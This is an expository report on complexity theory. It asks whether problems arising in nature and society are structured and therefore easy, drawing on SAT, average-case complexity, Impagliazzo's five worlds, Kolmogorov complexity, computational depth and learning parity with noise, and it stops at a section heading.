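# Are the problems that arise in nature and society structured and typically easy?

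## The argument and the complexity theory it relies on

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems take to solve, and how fast these requirements grow with the size of the input. Its best-known results give good reason to think that, for many problems in scheduling, routing, circuit design and logic, no algorithm can handle every input in a reasonable time. Yet engineers solve such problems every day, often on very large inputs. A common explanation is that physical law, evolution and human design produce these inputs and leave regularities in them that an algorithm can exploit. This report calls that explanation the structure argument. If it is sound, the results from complexity theory may place little limit on what a capable agent, human or artificial, can do.

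The standard example is SAT, short for satisfiability. The input is a logical formula over variables that can each be true or false, and the question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, give a small one:

(x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ ¬x3) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (x2 ∨ x3)

The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Each bracket is a clause, and each entry in a clause is a literal. The formula is true when every clause has at least one true literal, as happens when x1 and x2 are true and x3 is false. Three variables allow only eight assignments, which can be checked by hand, but each additional variable doubles the number.

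Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed independently in the 1970s that SAT is NP-complete, which roughly means that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. According to Szeider's *Parameterized Complexity of SAT and Related Problems*, a leading algorithm with a proven time bound needs up to 1.364ⁿ steps on a formula with n variables and three literals per clause. At n = 200 and one step per nanosecond, that would take twice the age of the universe. But Szeider's *Backdoors, Satisfiability, and Problems Beyond NP* (2014) reports that practical solvers went from handling about 100 variables in 1990 to about a million, which raised the number of candidate assignments from 10³⁰ to 10³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. SAT solvers also helped to validate parts of Intel's Core i7 processor, according to *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012).

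### Problems, instances and classes

In the technical sense, a problem is a general question with infinitely many possible inputs, and an instance is one of those inputs. For example, SAT is a problem, and the formula above is an instance of it. An algorithm's worst-case complexity is its longest running time on any instance of size n, as a function of n. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, calls worst-case analysis the "Murphy's Law" model of data, because it amounts to letting an adversary who knows the algorithm choose the input.

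An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Exponential time grows like 2ⁿ. At n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Theorists use "polynomial" as a stand-in for "efficient", but this is only a convention. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Such algorithms rarely turn up, and the convention has matched experience well enough for theorists to keep it.

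P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if the solution is hard to find. SAT is in NP because checking an assignment only means plugging in the values. Everything in P is also in NP. According to Aaronson, essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that the two classes differ.

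Theorists compare problems using reductions, which are fast translations from instances of one problem to instances of another that keep the answer the same. Suppose a solver accepts only clauses of up to three literals and the formula contains (a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d). We can replace that clause with (a ∨ b ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ c ∨ d), where y is a new variable. If a or b is true, setting y to false satisfies both new clauses; if c or d is true, setting y to true does; if all four are false, no value of y works. The new formula therefore has a solution exactly when the old one does, and repeating this replacement handles clauses of any length.

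A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Cook and Levin showed that every problem in NP reduces to SAT, so a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would yield one for every problem in NP. Roughgarden explains that if P and NP differ, any algorithm for an NP-hard problem gives a wrong answer on some inputs, takes more than polynomial time on some inputs, or both. The structure argument relies on the fact that NP-hardness doesn't determine how common these inputs are, or whether they ever arise in practice.

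### How a restriction on inputs changes the difficulty

2-SAT, which is SAT with at most two literals in each clause, is in P. Allowing one more literal per clause gives 3-SAT, which is NP-complete.

An algorithm can solve a 2-SAT formula by picking a variable, guessing that it is true, and following the consequences. Any clause containing the variable's negation loses one of its two literals, so the other must be true. That may remove a literal from another clause and force another value, and so on, with no further guesses needed. If this chain of forced values reaches a contradiction, the algorithm undoes it and guesses false. If that fails too, the formula has no solution. If the chain ends without a contradiction, every clause it touched is true, and the remaining clauses are unchanged from the original formula. The guess therefore can't have made a solvable formula unsolvable, so the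 algorithm keeps it for good. With n variables, there are at most 2n chains to follow, none longer than the formula.

In 3-SAT the same guess only cuts a three-literal clause down to two literals, which doesn't yet force the value of another variable. As these shortened clauses accumulate, a guess that caused no conflict at first can turn out to be wrong much later, and the search has to go back and branch. The splitting trick shows that 3-SAT is as hard as SAT in general, but it can't reduce clauses to two literals, because splitting (a ∨ b ∨ c) gives (a ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ b ∨ c), and the second part still has three.

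So a hard problem can contain a large, easily described family of easy instances, and someone who had only seen 2-SAT formulas would have no reason to think SAT is hard. Horn formulas, in which each clause has at most one literal without a "not", are another such family. But these families don't account for the success of SAT solvers in industry. *Recursive Backdoors for SAT* (2021) notes that many of the formulas solvers handle efficiently belong to none of the known easy classes. If structure explains the solvers' success, it is a less obvious kind of structure.

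### The premises

Stated in full, the structure argument has four premises:

1. Real instances come from a few kinds of source: physical law, evolution and human design.
2. These sources leave structure in the instances they produce.
3. That structure makes the instances easy for algorithms that someone can find.
4. Agents need to solve only instances of this kind.

The conclusion is that complexity theory puts little limit on what agents can do. This matters to the dispute over AI, where the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* rejects the claim that complexity theory implies AI systems will stay weak.

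Premise 1 is close to a truism, since everything in the world comes from physical law in some sense. It contributes to the argument only if the list of sources helps to establish premise 2, where "structure" has to mean some regularity that a random instance of the same size would lack. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, because an instance can be full of regularities that no known algorithm can use.

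Premise 4 is about agents and their goals, and Roughgarden offers clustering as an example that favours it. Clustering means sorting data points into coherent groups. Almost every natural way of stating it as an optimisation problem is NP-hard, yet simple algorithms regularly find the sensible groups in real data. One explanation is that clustering is hard only when the points form no meaningful groups, in which case nobody wants the answer. But Roughgarden, who finds the adversarial model of data "rather paranoid", makes an exception for security, where a codebreaker wants to solve exactly the instances that somebody else has tried to make hard.

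SAT researchers have widely accepted premises 2 and 3 for some time. Kautz and Selman reported in 2003 that solvers routinely handled structured problems with up to a million variables. Vardi (2010), in *On P, NP, and Computational Complexity*, asked how a "scary" NP-complete problem could be so easy, and answered that NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Vardi also cautioned that some formulas with a few hundred variables defeated every solver of the day, and that there was "no good theory" of why industrial ones did not. *Backdoors to Satisfaction* (Gaspers and Szeider, 2012) described it as widely accepted that the structure of real-world instances makes them easy for heuristic solvers. Fichte and colleagues still call "hidden structure" the standard view. These claims all concern SAT, and mostly instances that come from human engineering. Extending them to physics and evolution, and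 then to everything an agent might need to do, takes further argument.

### What "easy" can mean

The most concrete reading of "easy" is that a known algorithm is fast, which anyone can test by running it. The simplex method, from the 1940s, optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Roughgarden reports that it routinely solves linear programs with millions of variables, although Klee and Minty constructed examples in 1972 that force it to take exponential time.

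A weaker reading is that some algorithm would be fast, even if nobody has found it. Lipton (2009), in *SAT Solvers*, imagines a person who keeps receiving graphs and is asked to colour them with four colours so that no two neighbours match. The problem is NP-hard, but the person always succeeds because every graph they receive is planar, meaning that it can be drawn flat without crossing edges. Nobody in their world has the concept of planarity. The computer scientist Robert Harper, replying to Lipton, suggested that verification problems might similarly have polynomial-time solutions that nobody has looked for, because sending the problems to a SAT solver is convenient. This reading is hard to refute but may be of little use to an agent. Aaronson credits Gil Kalai with the thought that an efficient program for a task could exist but take exponential resources to find. Premise 3 therefore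 includes the words "that someone can find".

"Easy" may also mean that a good approximate answer is within reach. Halfspace's *NP-hard does not mean easy* (2023), a newsletter essay by the programmer Jeremy Kun, describes this in integer programming, where a solver optimises a linear function of whole-number variables. The user sets a tolerance, and the solver stops once its best answer is provably within that distance of the optimum. In Kun's experience, the exponential growth occurs in the last 0.01% of optimality, where proving an answer is the best becomes close to brute-force search. The tolerance can hide real losses. When one model covered both whole data centres and individual memory sticks, the solver could make many poor small decisions without noticeably affecting the total. Roughgarden also notes that for many problems even an approximately optimal solution is NP-hard to compute.

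Finally, an instance may be easy because it is small. At 50 variables, 1.364ⁿ is about five million steps, which a laptop completes in well under a second. Success at this size requires no structure, so it is not evidence for premises 2 and 3. It can still support the conclusion if the instances that matter to an agent are small.

### Why the claim needs a family or a distribution

"Polynomial" and "exponential" describe how running time grows as n increases without limit, so they apply only to infinite families of problems. Any single formula, however large, either has a solution or doesn't, so a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will give the right answer at once. A table of answers does the same for any finite collection of formulas. This is why theorists who want to classify chess must first generalise it to an n × n board.

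Conversely, Aaronson concedes that an asymptotic theorem need not logically imply anything about the sizes people care about, such as n = 10,000. The time a particular solver takes on a single instance is a valid measurement, but it describes the instance and solver together, and another solver may take a very different amount of time.

The claim that real instances are easy must therefore concern a family or a probability distribution. For a family, one chooses a feature of the input, measures it by a number k, and proves that some algorithm needs at most f(k)·nᶜ steps, where c is a constant and f may grow very fast. Researchers call such a problem fixed-parameter tractable. If f(k) is 2ᵏ, k is 10 and c is 1, a million-variable formula takes at most about a billion steps. *A Note On Tractability and AI* discusses the thesis that human cognitive capacities must be fixed-parameter tractable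 for features that stay small in practice. This thesis is close to a formal statement of premises 3 and 4. For a distribution, one specifies how instances arise at random and shows that an algorithm is fast on most of them. The field that studies this is called average-case complexity.

Either way, someone making the argument has to specify which family or which distribution they mean, and Aaronson finds it hard to explain what "structured instances" or the instances that "normally arise in practice" are supposed to be. This is a serious worry, because if "structured" just means "the kind that solvers do well on", premise 3 is true by definition and explains nothing.

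### Who doubts it

Others doubt the observation itself. Lipton reports a 2009 workshop at which Ed Clarke, who won the Turing Award and spent decades on hardware verification, said along with others that solvers easily handle all the SAT instances that arise naturally. Paul Beame, who helped Lipton with the post, was sceptical because people in verification had previously worked on PSPACE-hard problems, which theorists believe are harder than any in NP, so SAT seemed easy by comparison. He also pointed out that solvers sometimes fail, and that nobody could predict when. Beame added that correct designs tend to verify quickly while buggy ones are the difficult ones, and finding bugs is a large part of the purpose of verification. Lipton himself objected to premise 3, because the circuit for AES, a standard encryption scheme, is highly structured, yet SAT solvers don't appear to break it.

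Kun's doubts come from practical experience. At Google, integer programs for planning data centres soon outgrew what the best solvers could handle in about 12 hours, so the team had to split the problem into pieces and give up on a global optimum. Kun reports similar trouble in software package managers and in scheduling ranger patrols against poachers. Some of this would be expected even if the structure argument were right, because engineers enlarge their models until the solver can no longer solve them. Some of the trouble at Google was also numerical, because the quantities differed too much in scale for the solver's arithmetic. Still, these problems arose in ordinary human design, without anyone making them hard on purpose, and the people who needed the answers had to settle for less than they wanted.

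## Average-case complexity and which input distributions count as natural

A definition of "easy on average" has to specify how often an algorithm may be slow and still count as fast, and which input distributions are allowed. Leonid Levin proposed an answer to both questions in a two-page 1986 paper that founded the theory of average-case complexity. His theory classifies pairs of a problem and a distribution over its inputs, rather than problems alone.

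### When an algorithm counts as fast on average

Polynomial expected running time doesn't work as a definition of average-case efficiency because it can depend on the choice of machine, as Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) explain in *Average-Case Complexity*. Suppose all 2ⁿ inputs of length n are equally likely, and an algorithm takes n² steps on every input except one, where it takes 2ⁿ. The exceptional input has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so it adds only 2⁻ⁿ · 2ⁿ = 1 step to the average. Now run the same algorithm on a simpler machine that needs t² steps to simulate t steps. The ordinary inputs take n⁴ steps, which is still polynomial, but the exceptional one takes 2²ⁿ and adds 2⁻ⁿ · 2²ⁿ = 2ⁿ to the average, so the expected time is now exponential.

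The median isn't much better. An algorithm that is fast on 70% of inputs and takes exponential time on the other 30% has a polynomial median running time, yet few people would call it efficient. Any other percentile would be an arbitrary choice.

Levin's solution was to let an algorithm take very long on some inputs, provided that longer running times are correspondingly rarer. An algorithm runs in average polynomial time if there are a polynomial p and a constant ε > 0 such that, for every n and t,

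Pr[running time ≥ t] ≤ p(n) / t^ε

Equivalently, the average of (running time)^ε must be polynomial for some ε > 0. In the example above, taking ε = 1/2 undoes the squaring, so the exceptional input again adds just 1 to the average. A polynomial slowdown therefore changes ε but not whether the algorithm counts as polynomial on average.

Another equivalent version is closer to how people use solvers. The user chooses a failure rate δ, and the algorithm must stop within time polynomial in n/δ. It must either give the right answer or report failure, and it may fail with probability at most δ. A solver that quickly solves 99% of a company's formulas doesn't meet this demanding standard if, at every formula size, the other 1% take exponential time.

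### Computable and samplable distributions

Average-case complexity theory can't allow every distribution. Levin showed that under one particular distribution, discussed in the next section, a problem is easy on average only if it is easy in the worst case. So the claim that NP problems are easy on average under all distributions is equivalent to P = NP.

Levin considered only computable distributions, for which an algorithm can quickly compute the total probability of all strings up to a given string in dictionary order. The uniform distribution is an example. Ben-David, Chor, Goldreich and Luby argued that samplable distributions capture "natural" better. A distribution is samplable if some randomised algorithm can draw inputs from it in polynomial time, whether or not anyone can calculate the probabilities.

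Planted 3-SAT shows the difference between samplable and computable distributions. The sampler picks a secret assignment at random, picks m clauses at random from those the assignment makes true, and outputs only the resulting formula. This is quick, but computing the formula's probability is probably not. Any assignment that satisfies the formula could have been the secret one, so the probability is proportional to the number of solutions, and theorists believe that counting solutions is harder than finding one. Every computable distribution is samplable, but the converse would require fast algorithms for such counting problems.

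Impagliazzo and Levin proved in 1990 that for NP as a whole, the choice between computable and samplable distributions makes no difference. Their theorem concerns bounded halting, the problem of deciding whether some sequence of guesses leads a given program to accept a given string within a given time limit. Levin had already shown that if bounded halting is easy on uniformly random inputs, then every NP problem is easy on average under every computable distribution. Impagliazzo and Levin extended the conclusion to every samplable distribution.

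A sampler S is a function of its random coin flips r, so if its outputs are hard instances, deciding whether S(r) is a yes-instance should be hard for uniformly random r. This argument is incomplete because r may reveal the answer, as it does for planted formulas, where the coin flips include the secret assignment. Impagliazzo and Levin needed a more elaborate construction to avoid this problem.

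The theorem is little help with particular cases. Bounded halting is an artificial problem. If any NP problem is hard on average under a samplable distribution, then every NP-hard problem is hard on average under some samplable distribution, but that distribution may be very contrived. Bogdanov and Trevisan acknowledge that the theory is of little use when both the problem and the distribution are natural, which is the case that matters for the structure argument.

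### Nature as a sampler

Bogdanov and Trevisan remark that any distribution occurring in nature should arguably be samplable. This is a plausible reading of premise 1. A physical process, a population of organisms or a design office goes through a limited number of fairly simple steps, with some randomness. A computer, perhaps a quantum one, could simulate those steps and so draw from the same distribution. On this reading, premise 1 excludes the all-powerful adversary of worst-case analysis.

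It doesn't exclude an adversary with ordinary computing power. A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to the same value. Multiplying two large random primes is a well-known candidate. If one-way functions exist, a sampler can pick a random x, compute f(x) and publish it as a puzzle whose solution is any input that produces f(x). Every puzzle has a solution, and anyone can check a proposed one quickly, but nearly all of the puzzles are hard to solve. The Cook–Levin reduction turns them into SAT formulas.

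So even if nature is an efficient sampler, premise 3 doesn't follow. Someone defending the structure argument also has to show that the particular sampling processes found in nature and society don't behave like one-way functions.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds, each consistent with what theorists could prove. *The Observer World* (2026) and *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) restate his definitions.

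| World | What is true there | What efficient sources can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP | Only easy instances of NP problems |
| Heuristica | NP is hard in the worst case but easy on average under every samplable distribution | Hard instances, but only rarely |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist | Hard instances, but not together with their solutions |
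| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography doesn't | Hard instances together with their solutions |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Hard instances together with their solutions |

If the structure argument is meant to cover every efficient source, it requires that we live in Algorithmica or Heuristica. In Algorithmica the argument is redundant, because instances are easy with or without structure. In Heuristica it is correct, but premise 1 is enough by itself, because an instance is probably easy just by virtue of being produced by an efficient process.

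Part of the argument still holds in Pessiland, where one-way functions do not exist. If a sampler could turn coin flips into a hard instance together with its solution, the map from coin flips to instances would be a one-way function, because anyone who recovered suitable coin flips could rerun the sampler and get a solution. So in Pessiland, a source that starts from a solution and builds a problem around it, as a puzzle-setter does, would produce mostly easy problems.

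In Minicrypt and Cryptomania, the argument can hold only for particular sources. Bogdanov and Trevisan believe that one-way functions exist, which would put us in one of these two worlds, so the fully general argument is probably false.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow defends something like the narrower version. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, he describes a world called Optiland, which has the practical benefits of P = NP but still has secure cryptography. He thinks AI is taking us there, and asks what anyone could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do. The data-centre planning that Jeremy Kun described seems to be one answer. But Optiland is consistent with Cryptomania, and whether we live in Optiland depends on which instances people need to solve.

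### Random formulas and planted solutions

Random 3-SAT is a simple test case, where m clauses are drawn at random from all possible three-literal clauses on n variables. Whether a formula is likely to have a solution depends on the ratio m/n. Each clause rules out one-eighth of all assignments, so the expected number of solutions is 2ⁿ · (7/8)ᵐ, which falls below 1 when m/n passes about 5.19. Well above that ratio, hardly any formula has a solution. The actual threshold is lower, at about 4.27, because between the two ratios rare formulas with very many solutions keep the expected number above 1.

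Search-based solvers take longest near the threshold ratio of about 4.27. At low ratios there are so many solutions that most guesses still allow one, and at high ratios the solver reaches contradictions sooner. Near the threshold, a solver may fix many variables before it reaches a contradiction caused by an early wrong guess.

Zdeborová (2008), in *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems*, suggests that hardness is connected to frozen variables. Solutions of a random formula can form clusters, and a frozen variable has the same value in every solution in a cluster. An algorithm that gets such a variable wrong can't fix the mistake with a few local changes. Zdeborová used this idea to design "locked" problems, which are even harder for algorithms than random satisfiability.

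Random instances of an NP-complete problem can also be easy. Moore (2018), in *Computational complexity in physics*, gives the example of 1-in-3 SAT, which requires exactly one true literal in each group of three. It is NP-complete in the worst case, but its random instances behave like those of 2-SAT. Moore also points out that the most natural distribution for a problem isn't always clear.

The evidence that random 3-SAT is hard is the failure of known algorithms. Bogdanov and Trevisan report that no theorem supports the common belief that it is hard at certain ratios of clauses to variables. Theorists still use that belief as an assumption. Uriel Feige showed in 2002 that if it is right, some NP problems are hard even to approximate in the worst case.

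Stronger results exist for restricted kinds of algorithm. *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (Gamarnik, Moore and Zdeborová, 2022) reviews them for spin glasses, which are models of magnets with random interactions. The task is to find a configuration with nearly the lowest possible energy. In many of these models, any two such configurations are either very similar or very different, which is called the overlap gap property.

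This gap rules out near-optimal performance by stable algorithms, meaning those whose output changes only slightly when their input does. If one random instance is changed gradually into an independent one, a stable algorithm's output also changes gradually, from the original answer to one almost unrelated to it. At some point the output must pass through the forbidden range of similarity to the original, so the algorithm can't find near-optimal configurations at every step. This argument applies to several important methods, including simulations of physical relaxation, but not to every fast algorithm. Random systems of linear equations over true/false values can have a similar gap, yet Gaussian elimination solves them easily. Gamarnik and colleagues say that deriving hardness for spin glasses from P ≠ NP seems out of reach of known techniques.

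Planted problems test the structure argument more directly, because every instance contains structure that somebody put there. In the spiked tensor model, for example, a hidden vector determines a large array of numbers, random noise is added to each entry, and the task is to recover the vector, at least approximately. If the signal is too weak, the array doesn't contain enough information, and if it is strong enough, fast algorithms succeed. Many planted problems have a range in between where the data contain enough information but no known fast algorithm can extract it. In that range premise 2 is true by construction, and premise 3 fails as far as anyone knows. Whether real data fall in such a range depends on the strength of their signals, which has to be measured case by case.

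### From worst-case to average-case hardness

A proof that P ≠ NP implies hardness on average would rule out Heuristica. For some problems outside the NP-complete class, theorists can already link worst-case hardness to average-case hardness. One example is the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find x given g and y = gˣ in a suitable finite group. Suppose a program succeeds for most values of y. To solve a difficult y, one can pick a random r, run the program on y · gʳ, and subtract r from the result. The product y · gʳ is uniformly random for any y, so the program probably succeeds, and if it doesn't, one can try another r. The worst case is therefore no harder than the average case. Miklós Ajtai found a different link for certain lattice problems in 1996, but nobody has shown that these are NP-complete.

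There are obstacles to doing the same for NP-complete problems. Feigenbaum and Fortnow showed in 1993 that if a method like the one for discrete logarithms, in which each query follows a fixed distribution, worked for an NP-complete problem, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. The polynomial hierarchy extends NP to questions such as "is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a winning move?", and theorists generally believe that each extra alternation between "there is" and "for every" makes the problems harder. Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the result to every method that fixes its queries in advance and treats the average-case solver as a black box. These results don't rule out methods that adapt their queries to earlier answers or use the solver's code.

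Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma proved a weaker link in 2007. If NP has no fast randomised algorithms, then for every fast algorithm there is a samplable distribution on which it often errs. So no single fast algorithm can do well on every samplable distribution unless NP is also easy in the worst case. This is compatible with Heuristica, because the distribution depends on the algorithm, and another algorithm may do well on it.

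The best-known advance since then is Shuichi Hirahara's 2021 theorem. If every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average under samplable distributions, then every problem in it has a worst-case algorithm that takes at most about 2^(c·n/log n) steps, for some constant c. That bound is still far above polynomial, and the theorem assumes average-case easiness for the whole hierarchy, which includes far more than NP.

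In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) relate the gap for the hierarchy to two versions of the task of estimating the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within t steps. In both versions, an algorithm must accept strings that have a short program of this kind. In the looser version, it must reject only strings that have no comparably short program even when the time limit is a polynomial in t. In the stricter version, it must also reject strings that have none when the limit is only slightly more than t. They prove that the looser version is easy exactly when the hierarchy is easy on average, and that the stricter version is easy exactly when the hierarchy is easy in the worst case. Closing the gap therefore requires showing that if the looser version is easy, the stricter one is too. They also show that no proof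 can do this if it would still work when every program could call the same arbitrary extra subroutine, which rules out many standard techniques.

Their proof also indicates where the hard instances would be in a Heuristica-like world. If the looser version is easy, the time needed to solve an instance is roughly 2ᵈ, where d is the length of its shortest fast program (which gets some extra computational help) minus the length of its shortest program of any speed. For typical inputs, d is at most about log n, so the time is polynomial. The hard instances would be the rare ones whose shortest programs take a very long time to run.

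*ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) describes another way to rule out Heuristica, by proving that it is NP-hard to estimate, even very roughly, the size of the smallest circuit for a function. The paper's own hardness results cover a restricted type of circuit and assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

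In October 2026, three months after that paper, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted ETH. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so for large enough n it beats the 1.364ⁿ bound. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The algorithm therefore can't explain why practical SAT solvers succeed. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that the result gives nothing new for other NP-complete problems such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

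The refutation lowered Scott Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. According to his *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), it rose to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Fortnow notes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the P versus NP question is still open. A proof of P ≠ NP would eliminate only Algorithmica.

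## Why simple or structured inputs need not be easy

Testing premise 3 requires a definition of structure that doesn't refer to how hard the instances are to solve. The usual choice is compressibility, measured by the Kolmogorov complexity K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but almost certainly no very short program can print the results of a million coin flips. There are too few short programs to cover most strings, and fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant.

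Under this definition, premise 3 means that instances with short descriptions tend to be easy. A 1992 theorem shows that this is false without further conditions.

### The Li–Vitányi theorem

The universal distribution gives each string x a probability of about 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest description of x, so shortening the description by one bit doubles the probability. The number 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has a probability of very roughly 1 in 100,000, while a typical number of the same length has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰⁰. If simple inputs were easy, algorithms should do well on average under this distribution. But Li and Vitanyi (1992) proved, in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, that for any algorithm that always halts, the average running time on inputs of length n is within a constant factor of the worst case.

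The proof uses an input that is both hard and simple. Fix an algorithm A, and let xₙ be the input of length n on which A takes longest, choosing the first in dictionary order if there are ties. A short program can print xₙ by timing A on all 2ⁿ inputs and printing the first of the slowest. Apart from the number n, the program contains only A's code and a few lines for the search, and their length doesn't grow with n. So xₙ has nearly the shortest description possible for a string of length n. The universal distribution therefore gives it at least a fixed share 1/c of the total weight of all strings of that length. If A takes T(n) steps on xₙ, its average running time on inputs of length n under this distribution is at least T(n)/c.

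The constant c can be enormous, roughly 2 to the power of the length of the search program in bits. If that program takes 10,000 bits, the guaranteed share of xₙ is only about 2^(−10,000). The theorem therefore matters in practice only when the worst inputs are very easy to describe.

Structured inputs can be harder for an algorithm than random ones. Quicksort sorts a list by choosing one element, splitting the rest into smaller and larger ones, and repeating the process on each part. On a random list of n items it takes about n log n steps. If it always chooses the first element, a list that is already sorted takes about n² steps, because every split leaves all the remaining items on one side. Sorted and nearly sorted lists are common in practice, and Li and Vitanyi note that programmers turned to other methods or to randomised versions of Quicksort for this reason. Randomising fixed the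 problem with only a small change to the algorithm.

Li and Vitanyi thought the theorem mattered in practice because real inputs come from processes with short descriptions, and such processes produce distributions close to the universal one.

### Computational depth

The program that prints xₙ is short but extremely slow. At n = 100 it has to run A about 10³⁰ times. A defender of the structure argument can reply that no process in nature or society can run that long, so inputs like xₙ never turn up.

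To make this reply precise, let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t depends on the length of x. In *Computational Depth*, Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues define the depth of x as Kᵗ(x) − K(x), which is essentially the quantity d in the Heuristica result of Goldberg and colleagues. A string of alternating zeros and ones is shallow because its shortest program is also fast. A string of coin flips is shallow too, because the best program just contains the string and prints it. A deep string has short programs that print it, but they are all slow.

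The time-bounded universal distribution gives x a probability of about 2^(−Kᵗ(x)). Antunes and colleagues proved that an algorithm runs in average polynomial time under this distribution exactly when its running time is at most a polynomial factor times 2^(Kᵗ(x) − K(x)), where the exponent is the depth of x. One direction follows because, if an algorithm takes 2^(Kᵗ(x) − K(x)) steps on x, then x adds 2^(Kᵗ(x) − K(x)) · 2^(−Kᵗ(x)) = 2^(−K(x)) to the average, and these terms add up to less than 1. Deep inputs can take exponential time because they are correspondingly rare. As t grows to infinity, all depths shrink to zero and the result becomes Li and Vitányi's theorem.

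Charles Bennett had already proved, for a closely related notion of depth, that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow string into a deep one, and that a fast random process does so only with small probability. In *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, Antunes and Fortnow (2005) showed that, under an assumption about circuit size, a problem is easy on average for every samplable distribution exactly when, for every polynomial time limit used to define depth, some algorithm solves the problem in time exponential in the input's depth, again up to a polynomial factor.

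So the reply answers the 1992 theorem, because an efficient source will hardly ever produce inputs like xₙ. But premise 3 also requires the shallow instances to be easy.

### Pseudorandom generators

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) gives the example of JAX, a numerical computing library that produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

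Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a gigabyte of output. A program containing the seed and the generator's code can quickly print all eight billion bits, and may be only a few thousand bits long. Judged by compressibility, the output is almost entirely structured.

A pseudorandom generator's output is also shallow. If different seeds give different outputs, a typical output has no description much shorter than its seed, so the fast program that runs the generator on that seed is close to the shortest one. Coin flips are shallow as well. An algorithm whose running time was exponential in depth could therefore quickly decide, for typical strings of either type, whether some seed produces them. It could then tell the generator's output from coin flips, contradicting the definition of a pseudorandom generator. Deciding whether a seed exists is an NP problem, since anyone can check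 a proposed seed by running the generator. So if pseudorandom generators exist, some NP problems have hard instances that are simple and quick to produce.

### Learning parity with noise

Pseudorandom generators may seem a poor guide to nature, because cryptographers design them to be hard to analyse. Learning parity with noise is a much plainer problem. The task is to find a secret string of n bits from a series of observations. Each observation gives a random set of positions and whether the secret has an even or odd number of ones there, but the even-or-odd answer is wrong with some fixed probability, say 10%.

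The data contain a lot of structure. Once the sets of positions are known, describing m reports takes about n + 0.47m bits, compared with m bits if they were coin flips. The n bits specify the secret, and the 0.47m bits identify which reports are wrong. Without the errors, the problem would be a system of linear equations, which Gaussian elimination solves quickly.

Elimination adds equations together, which also combines their errors. At a 10% error rate, a sum of t equations is correct with probability ½ + ½ · 0.8ᵗ. For t = 50 that is about 50.0007%, so each sum carries almost no information.

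*Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) describes the best known way around this, an algorithm that Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published in 2003. It starts with a huge number of equations and groups those that agree on a whole block of positions. Adding two equations from the same group cancels the entire block, so isolating one bit of the secret takes a sum of about √n equations instead of about n. The method needs 2^(O(n/log n)) equations and a similar amount of time, which is only slightly better than trying all 2ⁿ secrets. A later variant needs far fewer equations but more time. Kothari and colleagues reported in September 2026 that nobody had improved on these two results in over 20 years, and as with random 3-SAT, the evidence for hardness is these failed attempts.

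A parity over many positions is an unusual pattern because any proper subset of those positions gives no information about it. Natural data may seldom contain such patterns because physical interactions mostly involve few variables at a time, but this fact about physics doesn't follow from the data being structured.

### Structure that only some algorithms can use

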